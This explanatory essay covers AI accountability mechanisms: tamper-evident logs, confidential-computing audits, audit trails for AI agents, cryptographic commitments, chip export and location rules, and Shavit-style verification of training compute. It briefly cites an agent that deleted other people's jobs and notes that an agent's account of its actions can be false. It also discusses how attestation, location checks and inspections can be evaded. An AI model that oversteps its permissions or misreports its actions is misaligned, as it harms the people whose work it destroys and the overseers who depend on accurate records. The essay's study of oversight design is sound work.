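A tamper-evident log shows that nobody changed an entry after others had seen its fingerprint, but it can't show that every action was recorded. If Anthropic had kept its staff logs in a Merkle tree, the tree would have passed every check and still contained nothing about the employee whose agent deleted other people's jobs.

Apple avoids this problem for software releases because phones only use servers whose software is in the log. Other organisations could copy the rule. For example, an AI company's storage system could release model weights only after logging the request, so that a thief could not get the file without leaving an entry.

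The software in the log may also be faulty, and a phone accepts any listed release whether or not it is safe. In August 2026 Apple paid $150,000 for a report of a PCC flaw that let an attacker write files with the highest level of access and redirect the servers' operating data (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*). The payment suggests that outside inspection works, but also that a serious flaw remained after two years of it.

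Before Meta launched its WhatsApp service, the security firm Trail of Bits found several vulnerabilities that compromised its privacy protections. Meta fixed them all. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns about "unmeasured" inputs, which the fingerprint doesn't cover. For example, if a server loads a settings file after producing its fingerprint, someone could change how the server behaves by editing that file, and the phone's check would still pass. NCC Group (2025), another security firm that reviewed Meta's service, cautioned that no such review could be exhaustive.

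These services also depend on their chips, because they process data in trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that are supposed to be closed even to whoever runs the machine. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier explains that these environments separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. Attackers with physical access to a server have broken some of these protections, and the operator has that access to all its own servers.

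Apple both designs the chips and runs the servers in its own data centres, so the separation Schneier describes is missing. PCC on Google Cloud is better in this respect because Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. A dishonest chipmaker would therefore need help from another.

Apple also hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) to audit how it prepares its servers. EY's *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) found the controls on this process effective from May 2025 to April 2026, before the expansion to Google Cloud. The opinion doesn't cover the integrity of Apple's AI services. Only Apple, its enterprise customers and members of one of its research programmes may rely on the audit. Others may read it if they agree not to rely on it.

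Some critics reject the approach for private messages. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg argues that its foundations are shaky against an adversary as powerful as Meta itself, and recommends running the AI on the user's own device. That is safer when a model small enough to run there can do the job. When the task needs a larger model, the realistic alternative is an ordinary cloud service, which protects users much less.

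Users may not understand these limits. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) reports a study in which greater transparency made people more comfortable sharing data, but some misunderstood what that transparency meant. Users could therefore trust a public log more than they should.

### Audit trails for AI agents

Missing log entries are especially dangerous with AI agents, which can start other agents and take hundreds of actions before anyone looks. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, examines three remedies: activity logs, identifiers that show which agent is acting, and real-time monitoring. Because people can also run agents on their own machines, where no AI company sees the activity, the paper considers how suppliers of computing power and software tools could help keep records.

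A tool's record is valuable because the agent doesn't write it. Suppose Anthropic's cluster had rejected any command to delete a job unless it came with proof that the command was already in the log. The sub-agent would have had to log its command first, no matter which employee had started the sub-agent. With a million entries in the log, the proof would add 640 bytes to the command. But a broken log would stop everyone's work, so engineers would want an emergency override, and they should have to record each use of it outside that log.

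The entry also has to identify who gave the agent its permissions, or it would have the gap criticised in the 2026 paper on Article 12. An agent's explanation of its actions can be false even if cryptography preserves it.

### Publishing proof of a secret record

Unlike Apple's server software, an army's prompts are secret and can't be published. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and colleagues proposed a method for a similar problem in American courts. Judges sign tens of thousands of secret surveillance orders a year, many of which let police obtain someone's data from a technology company. The public rarely learns whether the police complied with the orders.

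Under the proposal, a judge who signs an order immediately publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint computed from the order and a long random number. The random number stops outsiders from identifying the order by testing guesses against the fingerprint. When the secrecy ends, or when a higher court asks, the judge reveals the order and the number. Anyone who has both can recalculate the fingerprint, so the judge can't substitute a different order.

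The police and the company publish commitments too. They can add zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the police could prove that they asked for no more data than the judge allowed, while keeping the suspect's name secret.

The courts can also publish totals without collecting the orders in one place. Suppose three judges signed 4, 7 and 2 orders. The first splits 4 into three random-looking parts, such as 19, −25 and 10, and sends one to each of three servers. The second does the same with −8, 30 and −15, and the third with 5, 1 and −4. Each server adds the parts it receives, giving 16, 6 and −9, which sum to 13 orders. Each judge's count stays secret unless the servers pool their parts. Frankle and colleagues built a prototype and found that the method could work for the whole federal judiciary.

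### Whether it would work for classified AI

A defence department could adapt this by publishing one Merkle root a day for its AI logs. The root would be the same size whether the department had sent ten prompts or ten million, so a foreign spy could not use it to detect a surge in activity before an invasion. A year of roots would take up about 12 kilobytes.

If a scandal broke two years later, a judge or cleared inspector could demand the original entries and check them against the published roots, so the department could not rewrite the entries without being detected. The check would still work if the president had dismissed the inspector general in the meantime, because newspapers, courts and foreign governments would have copies of the roots.

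The department could publish how many searches covered Americans' data and how many of those had a warrant. It would need to take more care with a weekly count of recommended targets, which could reveal an operation before it began. Publishing those counts a year late, and in broad ranges, would still show Congress whether the use of AI was growing.

The method is worse at detecting missing entries than it would be in the courts, where the judge, the police and the company each hold part of the record. If the police demanded data without an order, the company could notice that no judge had published a matching commitment. With Claude Gov, the department writes the prompts, approves the use and keeps the only log. If a unit switched off logging for an afternoon, that day's log would be incomplete but its root would still be valid.

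The department would therefore need a second party in the system. The supplier could build the model's software to answer each prompt only after logging it, and a cleared inspector could use attestation to confirm that this software is running. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, defends using trusted execution environments (TEEs) for this kind of monitoring but accepts that they have many security problems. A defence ministry has the skill and physical access to attack its own chips, so the inspector would also need to examine the machines.

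Congress would have to decide in advance who can order the department to open an entry. If the defense secretary could refuse on national security grounds, as he already can with some of the inspector general's investigations, the public would have proof that a record existed but no way to have it read.

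## Inspection of computing power and model weights between companies and states

A defence ministry that keeps its AI logs secret would still find it hard to hide its chips. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. An inspector can count the chips, note their serial numbers and check a year later whether any are missing.

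Model weights are much harder to inspect than computing power, because they fit on a few hard drives and a thief can copy them without removing the original. Most proposals for checking AI across borders therefore start with compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models. Existing checks mostly run in one direction. The US government examines American-designed chips abroad, but no foreign government has a comparable view of the chips inside the United States.

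### Customer checks by cloud providers

Companies that rent out chips know things about AI developers that governments don't. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and co-authors examine how these providers could keep records and check customers for a regulator. Providers could verify customers' identities, classify their workloads and track how much compute they use.

Classifying a workload means working out roughly what the chips are doing without reading the customer's data. During training, thousands of chips exchange results constantly and run at a steady pace for weeks. Chips that answer the public's questions are busier by day than at night. Reinforcement learning, a form of training, is making the two harder to tell apart because the model generates huge numbers of answers, which looks much like serving customers.

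Accounting for compute is simpler because the provider can calculate it from the customer's invoice. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for training, the total is about 10²⁵ operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to pose a systemic risk.

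A developer that owns its data centres has no separate cloud provider to check it. Google rents chips to other companies and also trains Gemini on its own chips, so it would be reporting on both its customers and itself. A regulator would need to inspect the providers as well, because otherwise it would be most likely to miss the largest developers.

In November 2026 the United States made customer checks compulsory for many foreign data centres. Until then, the Commerce Department had held that renting out computing power was not an export, a position it first took in 2009, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

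The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres to have a licence to supply large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

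One of the rule's two notable exemptions applies to its separate licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The exporter doesn't need a licence if the recipient is American-owned and the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Requiring a record instead of permission is reasonable for an American company because US courts can reach it.

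The other exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for each user. The bureau thinks these systems pose less of a threat, and it is probably right. But chips used to train a recommender could be switched to training a language model the same day. Unless the data centre classifies the workload, the exemption relies on customers to report truthfully what they are running.

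A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres. The rule adds up the compute of "linked" data centres, which share work across a network, but an operator may not know that a customer has linked its chips to another operator's.

The United States lets Chinese companies buy some less advanced chips, but a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the buyers themselves to screen their remote users and keep out unauthorised ones.

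The November rule also removed the export-control category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in a wider set of rules that the government never enforced.

### Location checks on exported chips

A licence specifies where a chip should go, but someone still has to check whether it stayed there. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require non-US companies that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows where each chip is. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, and its records are used in the Commerce Department's audits, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

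The location-tracking tool uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a query within one millisecond, it can be at most 100 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

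The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start.

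The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would legally require checks of this kind on advanced chips sent abroad. It had not become law by 4 December 2026, but House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Politico called this "a significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

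In March 2026, a chip industry group that includes Nvidia objected that the bill's demands were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could meet the demands, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They did not put this in writing. Fleet Intelligence is now better evidence of feasibility than either statement.

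A draft published by the House Rules Committee listed several acceptable checks. An auditor could visit the site, the chip could respond to location queries, or a company headquartered in the United States could certify that it still had all its chips. A foreign owner could therefore face an audit in a case where an American company only had to sign a form. False certification is a crime, which deters most companies, but a company that had lost track of its chips might sign in good faith.

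The audits have a weakness too. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" visits, but Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice, so that the owner has no time to bring in borrowed chips or move suspicious ones out. Rehman has no legal training, but this objection doesn't require it. The committee also gave the Commerce Department a year to impose the first checks, up from 180 days in the original bill, so they might not start until late 2027.

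Rehman adds that the bill allows the department to keep a central record of every exported chip's location and user, but doesn't require it to. Without such a record, inspectors under a future treaty would have to start by guessing how many chips existed.

| Scheme | Who must submit to checks | Who receives the results | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | Foreign data centres with large Chinese customers | US Commerce Department | Recommender systems |
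| Fleet Intelligence | Non-US companies renting out Nvidia chips | Nvidia and US auditors | US cloud companies |
| Chip Security Act | Holders of exported chips | US Commerce Department | Chips that never leave the United States |

These omissions are reasonable if the aim is to catch smugglers, because chips can be moved within the United States without smuggling, but they would make no sense in an agreement about what AI models countries may train.

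### China's objection

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors, or hidden ways into a system, in its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches.

The regulator published no technical evidence of a back door in the H20. Its worry about the proposed features is more reasonable. A chip that answers location queries runs firmware (software built into the device) that an American company writes and can update. That firmware could also report how busy the chip is or shut it down on command. The Pentagon made almost the same argument about Claude when it warned that Anthropic might disable the model during a war.

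Chinese engineers could check for a back door if they were allowed to read the firmware and take apart chips they chose. Arms-control researchers have suggested a similar procedure for inspectors' instruments, in which the inspectors bring two identical devices and the host picks one to dismantle. This works less well for a chip with tens of billions of transistors, because a back door might be visible only to someone who already knew about it.

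In July 2026, after Congress moved to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the defence bill, China again objected, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### How Shavit's scheme works

A location check doesn't show whether a chip is forecasting the weather or training a model to attack power grids. The best-known proposal for finding out is *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard. The title refers to a language model that Google DeepMind trained in 2022. Shavit wanted to give governments confidence that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips for training that broke agreed rules.

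Suppose a company has agreed not to train any model with more than a set amount of compute. The scheme would work like this:

1. While the chips run, their firmware occasionally takes a fingerprint of the weights in memory and stores it where an inspector can later read it.
2. The company keeps a training record, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights from different stages.
3. An inspector picks chips at random and reads their stored fingerprints.
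4. For each fingerprint, the company has to produce the saved weights that match it.
5. The inspector repeats a short stretch of the training. If the record is genuine, the data and settings should turn one saved copy into something very close to the next. The results won't be identical, because chips round numbers slightly differently.
6. The inspector adds up the compute in the record and compares it with the limit.

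The fingerprint and the record only work together, because a fingerprint alone proves that some weights were on the chip but not how they got there, and a record alone could be made up. With both, a company that trained a forbidden model would have to invent a legal training run that passed through exactly the weights its chips had logged. Shavit treats this as an open technical problem, a new version of "proof of learning".

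The company could avoid all this by using chips that nobody knew about, so Shavit's last measure is to track chips from the factory to prevent anyone from secretly collecting a large number of them. The scheme exempts consumer devices such as gaming computers. This protects the privacy of millions of people and weakens oversight only a little, because ordinary computers are poorly suited to training large models.

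The inspector never needs to take away the weights, the data or the settings. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, whereas a fingerprint is 32 bytes long and can't be turned back into the model. Repeating the training is the delicate part, because a machine has to load the real weights. That machine could stay inside the company's building, cut off from any network, but both sides would have to trust it. The inspector would still learn how many chips the company has and roughly how busy they are.

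The design also dates from a time when most training happened in one long run in one place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters, which makes hidden clusters harder to find.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country has 100,000 AI chips and 1,000 of them are training a forbidden model, a chip picked at random has a 99% chance of not being one of the 1,000. The chance that 300 randomly picked chips include none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspecting 300 finds at least one chip training the model about 95% of the time.

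| Chips in breach, out of 100,000 | Chips inspected | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 460 | 99% |
| 100 | 300 | 26% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 1,000, all in an exempt class of 10,000 | All 90,000 others | 0% |

The number of chips inspectors need to check depends on the share in breach, so checking 300 would be enough for a country with a million chips if 1% of them were in breach. A smaller breach is harder to detect, but inspectors can return. If each visit had an independent 26% chance of detecting a breach of 100 chips, four visits would have about a 70% chance of detecting it.

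The calculation assumes that an inspector who picks a chip used in a violation always recognises it. If the test works only half the time, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%. The calculation also assumes that the owner can't predict the inspector's choice, which is why Rehman's complaint about periodic visits matters.

An exemption weakens inspections far more than any of these errors. If the 10,000 exempt chips belong to the army and include all 1,000 chips used for cheating, the inspectors could examine every other chip in the country and find nothing. If the exempt chips included only half of those used for cheating, 300 inspections of the rest would still find at least one about 81% of the time, but a government that intends to cheat has no reason to leave half of them open to inspection.

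Keeping the exempt class small helps less than one might expect. If a treaty let each army keep 2,000 H100s uninspected, each army's chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year at the rate used above, more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspection offers two models, one compulsory and one voluntary. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their civilian nuclear material. The five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty, but they have volunteered some civilian sites, and the agency chooses a few of these to inspect.

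Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which shows that countries can agree to unequal inspection. The states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons were promised help with nuclear energy, and that the five states allowed to keep them would eventually disarm. Many states without nuclear weapons now complain that those five have done little to disarm.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemption for the five recognized nuclear states doesn't defeat its main purpose, which is to stop more countries from getting the bomb, because everyone already knows those five have it. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement if its aim was to keep dangerous models from spreading beyond a few countries, but not if its aim was to limit what the United States and China train, since those two would be exempt.

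New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, gave both sides the same inspection rights. Each could inspect the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases up to 18 times a year to count warheads. The host could cover the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Shavit's fingerprints similarly let inspectors check model weights without seeing them.

Soviet objections to inspectors held up arms control during much of the Cold War, and the first agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spying, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). New START treated Russia and the United States equally, but its inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

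Satellites would be less useful for monitoring AI than for monitoring missile silos, which have only one purpose. They can spot a large data centre, but it looks the same whatever its chips are computing.

Iraq's case shows the risk of relying on declared sites. Iraq had accepted full IAEA inspection, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites during the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret programme, part of it at a complex they had been visiting. The agency later drew up an additional, voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

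### Proposals for mutual inspection

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for countries to verify claims about each other's development and use of AI. Unlike the American export rules, this kind of inspection would also cover the inspecting state's own chips. Many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace them. For example, an inspector who can walk through a data centre and follow its cables has less need for a tamper-proof chip.

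*Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals mainly with AI development that involves governments, so it can't leave state projects out. It also covers sites that a government hasn't declared. To find them, inspectors could study satellite and infrared images, ask suppliers which customers had bought specialised equipment, and rely on whistleblowers. They could also check a data centre's construction plans for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants, and install cameras to make sure nobody swaps the chips.

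*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency that would eventually inspect only the largest data centres, to protect trade secrets. Countries without approved regulation would lose access to advanced chips. That penalty would hurt importers much more than the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. The size limit would also exempt a government that kept its military AI in many medium-sized data centres.

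A military data centre is the hardest case. Even the pattern of its use could reveal an operation, and no army will let a foreign inspector read its prompts. But the inspector doesn't need the prompts to check a limit on training. The army could let the inspector count the chips and read a random selection of fingerprints, and hide everything else. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets a state under inspection cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

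That would still leave the fingerprints an army couldn't explain without revealing a secret model. A panel of engineers from neutral countries might examine the training record on a sealed machine and report only whether the training broke the limit. It is doubtful that a great power would accept this, but it requires much less disclosure than the open access that armies rightly refuse.

### Equal or unequal inspection

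Rivals are unlikely to agree to inspection on unequal terms. China has no reason to open its data centres to American inspectors while American data centres stay closed, and the Soviet Union refused for decades to let inspectors in at all. Equal inspection also lets each side check the other. If Chinese officials could confirm for themselves that no American laboratory was breaking a limit, they would have less reason to break it first.

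Espionage is the most serious objection to inspections. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on United Nations teams inspecting Iraq's weapons programmes. An inspector in an AI data centre could learn how a company connects and cools its chips, or which doors are unguarded. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists Western fear of Chinese spying among the main obstacles to an agreement, along with general hostility and China's resentment of the chip controls.

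Leaked weights would be worse, because a stolen model can't be taken back. If an inspector's device could read a chip's memory, whoever controlled the device could copy the model, and the precautions that companies take against their own insiders would do little to prevent it. Inspectors should therefore never bring in equipment that can store more than fingerprints, and the host should keep whatever they plug in. This risk is a reason to limit what inspectors can carry out of a building, but it doesn't require barring them from any building.

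Unequal capabilities are harder to deal with. The country with better models could lose more secrets in each visit, while the weaker one may not want its rival to know how far behind it is. They may also have very different numbers of chips. Suppose one has a million and the other 100,000, and each lets the other inspect 300. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding a secret project on 1,000 chips in the country with fewer chips, but only a 26% chance in the country with more. To make the chances equal, the country with more chips would have to let inspectors check about 3,000.
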